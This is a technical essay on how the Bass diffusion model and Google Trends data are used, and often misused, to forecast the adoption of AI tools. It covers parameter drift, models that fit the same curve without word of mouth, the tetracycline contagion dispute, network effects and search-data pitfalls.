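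But the theory describes the best case, in which adoption follows the Bass model exactly except for random variation in when each person adopts. In a market of 100 million people, that variation would be small enough to make the 2% gap at year 4 easy to detect. News stories, holidays and product launches cause much larger errors.

Baek and colleagues checked the theory against weekly Amazon product reviews, which they used as a stand-in for purchases. The error in the estimated ceiling shrank as the number of reviews grew, at about the predicted rate. They also studied US flu seasons with a closely related epidemic model. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak's height were off by more than 50%. When they gave the model the final estimate of the ceiling, almost 90% of the forecasts came within 50% of the actual height.

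Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that nonlinear least squares with a genetic algorithm gives unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. Individual estimates can still be far off in either direction, so this doesn't remove the limit. Outside information about the ceiling does help. To forecast Covid-19 infections, Baek and colleagues estimated ceilings for US regions that had passed their peak and applied them to similar regions that hadn't. For forecasts made long before the target date, this worked much better than using each region's own data. Someone forecasting AI adoption could try the same with countries or occupations, but only if some of them have already peaked.

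### How estimates drift as data are added

Marketing researchers noticed decades ago that the estimated ceiling, m, is often close to the latest total and rises as more people adopt. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured how the estimates changed for twelve innovations by refitting the Bass model as later observations came in. On average, a 10% increase in observed adoption came with a rise of roughly 5% in m, a fall of 10% in q and a rise of 15% in p.

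They then simulated data from the Bass model, so the model was correct by construction, and found drift of about the same size. The cause is ill-conditioning, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of coefficients. The bias is larger when the data are noisier, the series is shorter or the last observation is further from the true ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit can underestimate m and p by 20% each and overestimate q by 30%.

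If all three errors occurred together in the textbook case with a true ceiling of 100, the analyst would estimate m = 80, p = 0.024 and q = 0.49. The forecast peak would come at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with 38 cumulative adopters instead of 46. The share of adoption attributed to external influence would fall from 21% to 15%. So an early fit tends to underestimate the size of the market and overestimate the strength of word of mouth.

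Estimates don't always drift in that direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, used simulations and twelve real series to show that the direction depends on how the curve of new adopters is skewed. When the data are more skewed to the right than a Bass curve, with a longer tail of late adopters, p and the ceiling fall and q rises as observations are added. When the data are more skewed to the left, the estimates move the other way. A fall in q from one year's fit to the next is therefore not evidence that people have stopped recommending the product.

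A more flexible model can give less stable estimates. Bemmaor and Lee also fitted a more general model that lets people differ in how likely they are to buy. On the real data, it predicted the next observation more accurately than the Bass model, but its advantage shrank quickly for forecasts two and three steps ahead. Its estimates also drifted more than the Bass model's, in some cases even when the simulated data came from the general model.

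### Bass numbers published for AI tools

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) find only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models specific to AI, and the Bass study they cite is from 2020 and covers patents. Apart from the fits to search interest covered in a later section, the Bass numbers published for AI tools since 2024 are based on little evidence.

In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, Alpay and Alpay (2025) fitted the Bass model to 78 weeks of data on weekly active users of one firm's AI tool. It did worse than their model, in which early use driven by novelty fades while use driven by practical value grows. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, the Bass model scored 201 and theirs 156. Their model can dip and recover, as the number of active users often does, whereas a Bass curve can only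 rise. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one firm and much of the paper's other analysis uses synthetic data.

In *Forks at Midnight*, Holm and Adebayo (2026) estimate p = 0.038 for open-source AI from yearly counts of new projects that carry one of six AI-related tags on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One programmer can create dozens of projects, so the counts don't measure adopters, and it is unclear what the ceiling would mean. A Bass curve fitted to the years before the surge in generative AI predicted about a sixth as many projects as were created in 2023.

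The paper also contradicts itself by placing p above the 95th percentile of earlier estimates but giving that percentile as 0.04. It counts seven projects created in 2018 under the tag for LangChain, a programming framework released in October 2022, so some programmers must have added tags years after creating their projects. The counts therefore can't show when the tools spread, and the estimate of p is best ignored.

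The highest value of q comes from Hua (2026), who argues in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* that AI will end the keyboard's dominance in office work. Hua gives q = 0.8 for "voice and AI input", about twice the textbook average, and takes it as a sign of powerful network effects. Hua supports the number with no data series or fit, only a citation to a 2022 work by Berman and Israeli. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so the cited work almost certainly didn't measure the spread of the generative tools Hua discusses.

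Even a sound estimate of q = 0.8 would not be enough to date the peak, which also depends on p. With q measured per year, the peak comes after 4 years if p is 0.03 and after 7 years if p is 0.003. Hua uses the estimate to support fast adoption by individuals, and argues separately that organisations will take much longer to make voice their default, from 15 to 30 years in heavily regulated sectors. The timeline for organisations seems more careful, but it doesn't come from the Bass model.

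Other forecasters openly borrow their numbers. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes taking coefficients from similar products as one of three usual approaches before a product's launch. The other two are asking managers for their judgement and using Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and revise it as sales data arrive. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) uses borrowed Bass values because there was too little adoption data to estimate them.

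Borrowing parameters from another product is reasonable when the two products are alike, but that is hard to establish for AI. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) takes a logistic growth rate of 0.38 from the spread of internet access in China between 2001 and 2011 and applies it to AI capability, which isn't a measure of adoption. It also bases the inflection point on DeepSeek's rapid gain of users in early 2025, though that gain doesn't show when capability growth will start to slow.

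A logistic curve is a Bass curve with p = 0, so its steepness k corresponds to q. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* uses a calibrated k of 0.85 for AI agents. A fit to company surveys gave 0.25, and a fit to job postings gave 0.13, at which the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take about 34 years. In the paper's sensitivity test for the San Francisco Bay Area, changing the ceiling by 10% changes the 2027 forecast by 10%, while changing k by 20% changes it by at most 5%. The forecast therefore depends most on the ceiling, which early data determine worst.

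*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* does not use the Bass model because that model describes the spread of a single innovation. The index's three logistic curves also use preset values, and the curve for autonomous AI is assumed to be 30% less steep than the one for agentic AI.

### Active users and growing markets

The Bass model describes first adoption, but companies usually publish active users. Langrené and colleagues describe a variant of the model in which adopters quit at a rate μ and may later return on the same terms as newcomers. Without its random component, the number of active users follows

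S′ = pm + (q − p − μ)S − (q/m)S².

This is still a constant plus a multiple of S minus a multiple of S², as in the ordinary Bass model. Active users therefore follow an exact Bass curve with the wrong coefficients, and no measure of fit can reveal the error. Suppose the true values are the textbook ones with m = 100, and users quit at a rate of 20% a year. An analyst who fits the ordinary model to active users will find a ceiling of 54, p = 0.055 and q = 0.21. The fitted q understates word of mouth by almost half, and the fitted p nearly doubles external influence. The fitted ceiling is only the level at which departures balance arrivals.

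If people who quit rarely return, active users can peak and then decline, which a Bass curve can't reproduce. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that can buy both AI tools and insurance against AI failures, and it avoids this problem by tracking current use and first adoption separately. Analysts of real products can do the same only when a company publishes both figures.

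The Bass model also assumes a fixed m, but the market for an AI tool can grow as the company adds languages, a phone app or a free version. For example, suppose a chatbot opens to 20 more potential users each year for five years, until 100 people have access. If there is no word of mouth and 30% of those who have access but haven't yet adopted do so each year, the numbers of new adopters in years 1 to 8 are 6.0, 10.2, 13.1, 15.2, 16.6, 11.6, 8.2 and 5.7.

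An ordinary least squares fit accounts for 96% of the variation in these numbers and gives a ceiling of 89, p = 0.08 and q = 0.55. Nobody in the example influenced anybody else, but an analyst would conclude from this q that word of mouth was unusually strong. The early acceleration produces a high q because q is the only parameter in the model that can make adoption speed up.

Real markets for AI tools may widen in bursts. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracks cumulative adoption of coding agents, AI tools that write and change software, in 26,883 GitHub projects from January 2025 to February 2026. Adoption sped up in late February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around the time of several other releases. It slowed between September and December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. A Bass curve has at most one inflection point, so anyone fitting one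 in December would probably have mistaken the slowdown for the approach to a ceiling.

Roman and Bertolotti replace the Bass model's fixed market with a capacity that grows as related technologies develop, and a generalised Bass model multiplies the hazard rate by outside factors such as price changes. But each extension adds parameters that must be estimated from the same short data series. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the Bass model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more. A forecaster with two years of monthly data on a chatbot would do better to measure the growth in access separately, for example from the company's launch dates by country, than to estimate it by fitting the model.

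## Why one curve can fit several explanations

The Bass model is built on the assumption that adopters influence other people, but a close fit is not evidence that they do. In 1994 the marketing researcher Albert Bemmaor showed that a model in which nobody influences anybody can produce exactly the same curve.

### Bemmaor's derivation

In this model, whose formulas Bemmaor and Lee set out in full, the probability that a person has adopted by time t is

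F(t|η) = (1 − e^(−bt)) exp(−ηe^(−bt)).

The constant b is the same for everyone, and η measures how reluctant the person is. Because the formula multiplies two probabilities, it describes someone who adopts once two independent things have happened. An accountant might need to hear about a chatbot and also come across a task it could do. The factor 1 − e^(−bt) is the chance that she has heard about it, if news reaches her at a constant hazard rate b. The other factor, the chance that a task has come up, starts at e^(−η) and climbs to 1, more slowly for larger η. Neither factor depends on what other people do.

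Bemmaor assumes that reluctance, η, follows a gamma distribution over positive numbers, with shape α, scale β and average αβ. When α = 1, its density is (1/β)e^(−η/β), so low reluctance is most common and extreme reluctance is rare.

The population curve is the average of F(t|η) over everyone. The factor 1 − e^(−bt) doesn't contain η, so only the other one needs averaging. Writing x for e^(−bt) and taking α = 1,

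∫₀^∞ e^(−ηx) (1/β)e^(−η/β) dη = 1/(1 + βx).

For any other α the integral is 1/(1 + βx)^α, so

F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α.

With α = 1, b = p + q and β = q/p, this formula is the solution of the Bass model. The two curves are identical, so no one could tell the models apart even with perfect data on total adoption.

The textbook averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year give b = 0.41 and an average reluctance of 12.7. The people behind the curve then look like this:

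| Reluctance η | Share of people less reluctant | Hazard rate at launch, per year | Years until a 50% chance of having adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| 12.7 | 63% | 0.000001 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 91% | practically 0 | 9.3 |

Everyone's hazard rate rises towards 0.41. The population average at launch is 0.03, which is p. On this reading, p measures how ready people are on the first day, and the ratio q/p measures their average reluctance. A marketing manager who took q = 0.38 as the strength of word of mouth would be wrong, because there is no word of mouth in this population.

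Young's proof that independent adoption can't speed up still holds, because it assumes that each person's hazard rate stays fixed, and here every rate rises. But the resulting curve is identical to a Bass curve, so it passes Young's test for contagion even though people adopted independently. The formula also doesn't explain why the rates rise. Growing familiarity, a falling price or a better product could each raise them.

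The match needs an unusual formula for individuals and an α of exactly 1, but it is less contrived than it looks, because real data are noisy and an α near 1 would do almost as well. When Bemmaor and Lee fitted both models to twelve innovations, leaving α free reduced the squared error in eleven cases. The exception was tetracycline, an antibiotic that sociologists used for decades as their leading example of word of mouth. The two models' errors there were the same to two decimal places.

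### Thresholds for price and quality

People can also act at the same time because something outside the group changes. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, in response to the rain rather than to one another.

Economists, notably Paul David and Paul Stoneman, have explained adoption curves in this way. David studied the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper was worth buying only on a farm large enough to spread its cost, so farms of different sizes had reason to buy at different times. More generally, each person has a reservation price, the most they would pay, and adopts when the price falls below it. If ρ(t) is the price and H(ρ) is the share of people whose reservation price is below ρ, then

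F(t) = 1 − H(ρ(t)), and F′ = −h(ρ)ρ′,

where h is the density of reservation prices. The flow of new adopters is the number of people on the margin at today's price multiplied by the speed at which the price is falling. As Van den Bulte and Lilien note, a steadily falling price and a bell curve of reservation prices produce a perfect S-curve.

The same group of people can produce a different adoption curve if the price changes differently over time. Suppose the highest price each person would pay for an AI subscription averages $20 a month, with a standard deviation of $5.

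| Month | Steadily falling price | Adopted | Price cut twice | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | 2% | $30 | 2% |
| 2 | $26 | 12% | $30 | 2% |
| 4 | $22 | 34% | $30 | 2% |
| 6 | $18 | 66% | $22 | 34% |
| 8 | $14 | 88% | $22 | 34% |
| 10 | $10 | 98% | $10 | 98% |

Black-and-white television in the United States shows how close this can come to a Bass curve. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, start from a price of $1,283 in 1946 that fell by about 13% a year relative to incomes. They use the 1960 distribution of family incomes and assume that a family would spend up to one-eleventh of its annual income on its first set. The second column gives the shares these inputs imply. The other columns come from two published Bass fits to the sales figures, by Bass and by the marketing researcher Barry Bayus.

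| Years after 1946 | Income and price alone | Bass's fit (p = 0.028, q = 0.25) | Bayus's fit (p = 0.016, q = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 69% |
| 15 | 91% | 86% | 95% |

After ten years the two Bass fits differ from each other by almost as much as the threshold curve differs from either. The one-eleventh share is an assumption, and another value would shift the curve in time. The threshold curve also rises too early. Kandler and Steele get a better match by multiplying the share of people who can afford a set by the share who want one, and assuming that the desire for a set spreads by word of mouth. They conclude that one usually cannot tell from a curve alone which factor dominated.

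Word of mouth and price can also be hard to separate because adopters affect the price. Television sets became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of them, so each buyer made the next purchase slightly more likely without speaking to anyone.

For AI tools, quality probably matters more than price. A lawyer might ignore a chatbot that invents citations and start using it as soon as it stops. AI companies release new models every few months, and each release can meet another group's threshold. A run of small improvements would then produce a smooth S-curve, and one large improvement would produce a step. *Agentic Much?* found that adoption of coding agents sped up around several releases, as the threshold account predicts, but news coverage of the releases could also explain this.

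Word of mouth can keep adoption growing even if the model and its price stay the same. But if people are waiting for a better tool, growth stops when the tool stops improving. An apparent ceiling may then only be the number of people for whom the current model is good enough, and a curve fitted to past data can't predict how the next release will change that number.

### The tetracycline dispute

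The drug company Lederle launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities took it up, and published the results as *Medical Innovation* in 1966. Their team searched pharmacy records from three days in roughly every month over 16 months, which dated each sampled doctor's first tetracycline prescription far more reliably than memory could. Interviewers also asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussed cases with.

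*Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) reconstructs the argument that Coleman and colleagues made from a drug's adoption curves. The argument relies on the contrast between the concave curve of independent adoption and the slow start of contagion. Adoption rose faster among doctors whom many colleagues had named than among those nobody had named, and Coleman and colleagues took this as a sign that professional conversations had spread the drug.

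Burt fitted the Bass model to the 125 doctors whose adoption could be dated from the records. With time in months, the estimates were p = 0.081 and q = 0.207, which would mean that word of mouth accounted for about half of the adoptions. For doctors named by at least four colleagues, q was 0.409 and the share would be about 70%. For doctors nobody had named, q was 0.102, less than its standard error. On the standard interpretation, these estimates support Coleman and colleagues.

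Burt nevertheless doubted that contagion was the main force, because the curve had no slow start. Burt also found that doctors tended to adopt when others with similar positions in the network did, rather than when their advisers did, which suggested rivalry more than advice. The estimates were also unstable. In Bemmaor and Lee's refits, q fell from 0.32 with ten months of data to 0.21 with seventeen.

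Van den Bulte and Lilien re-examined how companies had sold tetracycline. Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, and sent sales representatives to visit doctors. Tetracycline was chemically similar to two successful existing antibiotics. It had fewer side effects than the three existing broad-spectrum antibiotics and cost the same, so doctors had little reason to ask a colleague whether it was safe to try. When interviewers asked what had first influenced them, 57% of doctors credited sales representatives and 7% credited colleagues. But when doctors listed their sources of information in order, colleagues were the most common final source, at 28%, against 5% for sales representatives, so colleagues may have helped some doctors decide.

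Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month from the doctor's age, journal subscriptions, hospital position and interest in science, and from the share of the doctor's contacts who had already adopted. They measured contacts in four ways, two based on advice and discussion and two on similar positions in the network. When the model left out advertising, contagion was statistically significant under all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the greatest exposure to adopters as for doctors with none.

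They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, assuming the effect of each month's advertising faded by 25% a month. All four contagion effects became statistically insignificant, and two turned negative. Lederle's advertising had a significant effect in every version, while its competitors' had none. A model with advertising and no contagion fitted about as well as one with both.

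The result changed because Lederle's accumulated advertising had risen almost in step with the number of adopters. Leaving out advertising made its effect look like the influence of other doctors. Coleman and colleagues may have overlooked advertising partly because of how their project began. The drug company Pfizer had commissioned it to learn whether advertising in a medical journal was worthwhile, and the researchers turned it into a study of social networks.

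The reanalysis can't distinguish advertising from anything else that grew over the same months, such as published evidence about the drug, because its advertising measure is the same for every doctor in a given month. Within any one month, though, doctors with more adopting contacts were not noticeably more likely to adopt. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that their model could have missed a moderate influence from colleagues on the final decision, because it doesn't separate hearing of a drug from judging it. Sociologists have kept arguing over these records, and a later analysis that grouped doctors by city and month found that the network did contribute to adoption.

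Doctors do seem to influence one another in some cases. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found contagion for a newer drug after controlling for marketing. Its data included sales calls on individual doctors, so marketing could vary from one doctor to the next, unlike in the tetracycline data. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found effects from both marketing and contagion in Manhattan. It estimated a "social multiplier" of about 11%, roughly the extra adoption that marketing gains through word of mouth.

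### How a network skews the curve

Even when word of mouth is the only cause, the curve depends on who knows whom. In a Bass curve with small p, the flow of new adopters rises and falls at about the same speed. *Network Traces on Penetration* (Dover, Goldenberg and Shapira, 2012) shows that this symmetry disappears when some people have far more contacts than others.

In their model, q is the rate at which one adopter persuades one particular contact. Let k be the average number of contacts, σ² the variance and k_min the smallest number anyone has. Early on, the flow of new adopters grows exponentially at the rate

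q(k + σ²/k − 2) − 3p,

and near the end it shrinks at the rate k_min·q + p.

Variance in how many contacts people have speeds up early adoption, because the tool can reach well-connected people through more links, and once they adopt it they expose many others. Adoption is slow at the end because the remaining people have few contacts who could persuade them.

Suppose that each adopter influences each contact to adopt at a rate of 0.01 a month (q) and that almost no one adopts without such influence (p is negligible). If everyone has exactly 10 contacts, new adoptions grow at 8% a month and later decline at 10%. If instead 95% of people have 5 contacts and 5% have 105, the average is still 10, but new adoptions grow at about 56% a month and decline at 5%. An analyst who assumed that the decline would mirror the growth would badly underestimate the number of late adopters. Dover and colleagues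 find that in heavily skewed networks up to 75% of adopters can come after the peak.

They also infer the network's structure from the curve. For eight groups on the social network Friendster, they used only the dates on which members joined to infer how contacts were distributed, and the inferred type of distribution matched that of the actual network. Their forecasts, made from the first 15% of adopters, were more accurate than those of the Bass model and Bemmaor's model. The method assumes contagion throughout, constant marketing and little overlap among people's contacts.

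A lopsided curve therefore doesn't prove that the network is lopsided. An ordinary Bass curve with q = 2p also has 75% of its adopters after the peak. Bemmaor's general formula assumes that nobody persuades anybody. When β is large, new adoptions in that formula grow at a rate of about αb and later decline at a rate of b. With α = 11 and b = 0.05 a month, they would rise and fall about as fast as in the example with highly connected people.

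### Data that can separate the explanations

The competing explanations make different predictions when an analyst looks at more than one total. In the table, "independent adoption" means Bemmaor's model, and "thresholds" means price or quality thresholds.

| Data | Word of mouth | Independent adoption | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows whom | People adopt sooner if their contacts have | Contacts' adoption makes no difference | Contacts' adoption makes no difference |
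| Launches at different dates | Speed depends on the number of local adopters | Each place follows the same curve, counted from its own launch | Places speed up on the same calendar dates |
| Price and release dates | Adoption builds gradually after the change | Adoption does not respond | Adoption jumps at the change |
| Free access for some members of a group | The other members adopt faster | The other members are unaffected | The other members are unaffected |

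Giving a few people free access could be an especially useful way to tell contagion from independent adoption. In one of Burt's illustrations, pure contagion that starts with one doctor out of 125 reaches 16% of the doctors by the end of the study period. If it starts with ten, it reaches 70%. If doctors adopted independently, the nine extra early users would change nobody else's decision. A company could run this test with an AI assistant by giving early access to a few employees in randomly chosen offices and tracking whether their colleagues adopt it.

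Launch dates are useful only if the order of launches has nothing to do with demand. Hybrid corn spread across the United States outward from Iowa. Griliches attributed this pattern largely to the seed companies, which began with regions that had large farms and a lot of corn, although it also looks like farmers copying their neighbours. Similarly, an AI company may launch first in the countries where it expects the most customers.

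Model releases pose a different problem, because the new model and the news about it arrive together. A price cut in one country but not its neighbour gives a cleaner comparison, as long as the company doesn't advertise the cut heavily.

Comparing many products within one population can also help separate the explanations. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves* pools the curves of many songs adopted by radio stations. It uses the traditional rule that an S-curve indicates spread within the group and a concave curve indicates outside influence, such as bribery of stations. Bemmaor's result undermines that rule for any single song. But if the same stations choose among all the songs, their general reluctance can't easily explain why one song's curve is concave and another's is an S.

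Network data can also mislead, because friends tend to be alike. Two programmers who are friends may both adopt a coding agent in the same week because they do similar work. *Contagion in Prescribing Behavior Among Networks of Doctors*, a commentary, cites a 2010 working paper by Shalizi and Thomas, who argue that this similarity, called homophily, is "generically confounded" with contagion in observational studies of networks. To identify contagion, researchers therefore need to know who is connected to whom and also have some reason, such as random early access, why one friend adopted first.

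## What search data can and cannot show

Few people who study AI tools know which users are connected, and fewer still can give early access to a random group. But anyone can get a free weekly curve from Google Trends, which charts how often people have searched Google for something since 2004. Some researchers fit the Bass model to these curves and interpret the result as adoption. That works only if searches follow adoption closely, and there are many reasons they may not.

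### How Google makes the number

Google computes Trends from a sample of the billions of searches it handles each day. In its help pages, Google explains that it divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. It ignores repeated searches by one person within a short time and leaves out internal searches made by its own AI features. It also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy.

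Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026), in *From Search to GenAI Queries*, write the calculation as a formula. If n(t) is the number of searches for a term in week t and N(t) is the number of all searches that week, then

index(t) = 100 × [n(t)/N(t)] / max(n/N),

where max(n/N) is the term's highest share in any week of the chosen window.

Suppose people searched for a chatbot 1 million times in January, out of 1 billion total searches, and 2 million times in December, out of 2 billion. Searches for the chatbot doubled, but their share of all searches stayed at 0.1%, so the index is 100 in both months. A flat line therefore means that searches for the tool grew as fast as total searches.

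Dividing by the peak has a different effect. In the table, searches for a chatbot rise steadily for five months, jump in month 6 when it becomes front-page news, and then return to their earlier path.

| Month | Searches per million | Index, downloaded after month 5 | Index, downloaded after month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 | 38 | 4 |
| 3 | 31 | 62 | 6 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 8 |
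| 5 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 500 | – | 100 |
| 7 | 60 | – | 12 |

Someone who downloaded the series after month 5 would see strong growth, but someone who downloaded it two months later would see a nearly flat line with one spike, although the early searches were the same. Google also rounds the index to whole numbers, which distorts small values most. In the later download, 73% growth in searches per million in month 2 appears as 100%, and 63% growth in month 3 appears as 50%.

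The index does not count people. If a Bass model fitted to it gives a ceiling of m = 2,400, that means 2,400 index points, and converting them into users requires another data source.

Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for psychologists, explain that Google uses 0 for periods in which the number of searches fell below an undisclosed privacy threshold, and displays very low interest as "<1". A 0 is therefore missing data and doesn't mean that nobody searched. Zeros are most likely when a tool is new, which is also when Young's models of adoption differ most from one another.

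### How far repeated downloads disagree

Google draws a new sample of searches each day, so a request made on Monday and repeated on Tuesday can return different numbers for the same past week. Moon and Barlev downloaded the same series on six days for a rare search ("I'm sad") and a common one (the topic of sadness), in the whole United States and in each state. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when downloads agree perfectly and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Series without any zeros averaged 0.95, and series with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73. Series with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them useless.

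In 2020, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues tested Google's assurance that differences between downloads of the same data were marginal and affected only rare searches. For *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, they repeated identical requests over several weeks for three German words: *Sofa*, *Dachdecker* (roofer) and *Kurzarbeit* (a scheme that shortens working hours in a crisis). The table gives the average spread between downloads as a percentage of the mean. Google chooses the time unit according to the length of the window.

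| Word | Hourly values | Daily values | Weekly values | Monthly values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa (most searched) | 87% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Dachdecker | 33% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Kurzarbeit (least searched) | 38% | 34% | 75% | 101% |

Google returns weekly or monthly values for windows longer than about eight months. For the two steadier words, these windows gave fairly consistent results, but shorter ones often didn't. The number of searches explained only a quarter to a half of the variation in how much the downloads disagreed.

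*Kurzarbeit* has the search history most like a new AI tool's. Few Germans searched for it until the pandemic, when many did at once. Its early values are therefore mostly zeros, and the rest differ enormously between downloads. The early curve of a chatbot that suddenly became famous could be just as unreliable, even in data covering several years.

Behnen and colleagues also compared the downloads in pairs, testing statistically whether both samples could have come from the same population of searches. Up to 35% of pairs failed, depending on the word and the window. The test ignores dates, so two downloads could pass it and still have their peaks in different weeks.

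Moon and Barlev argue that common searches don't produce such erratic results. They discuss a 2023 paper that concluded nobody should use Google Trends after one query returned wildly different curves on different days, and reply that the query was too rare to clear the privacy threshold consistently. Their evidence supports them for popular terms in large countries, but it offers little reassurance to someone studying a specialised coding tool in a small country.

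Researchers seldom check search data thoroughly. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, a 2025 review by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, examined 360 studies published up to December 2021. Only 58% gave any reason for their choice of search terms, and 35% tested whether the terms measured what they were supposed to. 7% downloaded more than one sample, and 15% treated the difference between Google users and the general population as a problem. Four studies did all of these things. About a quarter omitted basic details such as the region or the time unit, so other researchers couldn't repeat the download.

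Peer-reviewed studies did no better than the others. Repeated sampling became more common, but the share of studies that tested their search terms fell from 44% in 2014 to 33% in 2021. The review ends before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people who study AI tools are more careful.

### Names with other meanings

Search counts for a popular term can include searches for something else. Moon and Barlev repeated an earlier comparison of 100 animal species that had found the lion to be the most popular. They traced a July 2011 jump in searches for "lion" to Apple's release of a Mac operating system called Lion. In the years before that release, people searched more for tigers.

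Many AI tools have names that people also search for with other meanings in mind. Claude is a common first name in French, Gemini is a star sign, a copilot helps to fly an aeroplane, and web designers look up how to change the cursor on a page. Microsoft has also given the name Copilot to several products, so even a search clearly about AI may not be about the Copilot the analyst is studying.

Searches for a name's other meanings can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. Suppose people make 50 searches per million for the older meanings every month, while searches for the AI tool double each month from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. The totals are 60, 70, 90 and 130, so monthly growth appears to rise from 17% to 29% and then 44%. An analyst who mistook these totals for a count of adopters would rule out contagion at constant rates, under which percentage growth never rises. Subtracting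 the average from before the tool's launch would fix the error, provided that searches for the older meanings stayed the same.

Google offers "topics", which group searches by meaning across spellings and languages, and "categories", which limit searches to a field such as science. Neither is fully reliable. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025), in *Setting trends with google*, found a German phrase for electronic patient records that scored higher as a plain search term than as a topic, even though the topic should have included it. When they limited searches for "Corona" to food and drink, the disease still scored higher than the beer. Moon and Barlev found that the topic "Weather" appeared to leave out the Spanish words for weather, so Spanish-speaking countries other than Spain seemed to have no interest in it.

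Hölzl and colleagues recommend using plain search terms rather than Google's topics by default, since nobody outside Google knows how it assembles a topic. This is good advice for "chatgpt", which has no other meaning, but the term "claude" would also include searches for Claude Monet. A longer phrase such as "claude ai" avoids most of those searches but misses people who type only the name, and their number probably grows as the tool becomes better known.

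### Why people type a tool's name

Many people search for a website's name just to reach the site. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (Bauckhage and Kersting, 2014) cites a finding that more than a quarter of all searches are of this kind. Someone who reaches ChatGPT by searching "chatgpt" every morning may add to the index each day for months. When she installs the app, she stops searching, though she may use ChatGPT more than before.

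A search index can fall while use is growing if a smaller share of users reach the tool through Google. Suppose a chatbot goes from 40 million weekly users to 100 million, while the share who reach it through Google falls from 35% to 12%. The number who search for it falls from 14 million to 12 million. If total searching hasn't changed, the index drops by about 14% even though the chatbot has two and a half times as many users.

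Search counts are also unreliable for comparing products, because some people reach a product by searching for it and others open its app directly. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* tracks worldwide searches from January 2022 to October 2025 and counts queries such as "chatgpt login". Ahrefs, which sells search data, acknowledges that people use apps without searching for them. Facebook ranks below ChatGPT but has far more monthly users, about 3 billion, so the ranking doesn't reflect use. A new product whose users haven't yet installed an app will attract more searches per user than an older one whose users have.

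News coverage leads some people to search for tools they may never use. Google publishes a list of surging searches, which Urman, Hannák and Baumann saved daily for over a year in 125 countries (*GoogleTrendArchive*, 2026). The median length of the 7.6 million surges was 3.3 hours. If a news story raised searches for a chatbot to ten times their normal level for that long, the weekly total would rise by about 18% and the monthly total by about 4%. But a story that stays in the headlines for days, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025, can set the peak for the whole window and make every other value look smaller.

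School holidays cause regular dips in searches for ChatGPT. Ben-Zion and colleagues tracked these searches in India, Brazil, Argentina, the United States and the United Kingdom. Searches fell in December and January and again in the middle of the year, then recovered when classes resumed. The study counted only searches that Google places in its science category, where students are probably overrepresented, so the dips in all ChatGPT searches may be smaller. Even so, an analyst whose data end in July could mistake the start of the summer holidays for an inflection point in adoption.

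### When chatbots replace searches

AI tools also change the total number of searches, which Google divides by when it calculates a search term's popularity. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used desktop browsing records from 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025 to compare households that had started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household began using ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks later they were about 39% below their earlier average.

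Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose date OpenAI chose. On February 5, 2025, it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Existing ChatGPT users without accounts showed no detectable overall change in their ordinary searches compared with households that had previously used Google's Gemini. Only those who had searched little before cut back, by about 36%. The 39% figure may therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect, though the second comparison measures something different because those households were already using ChatGPT.

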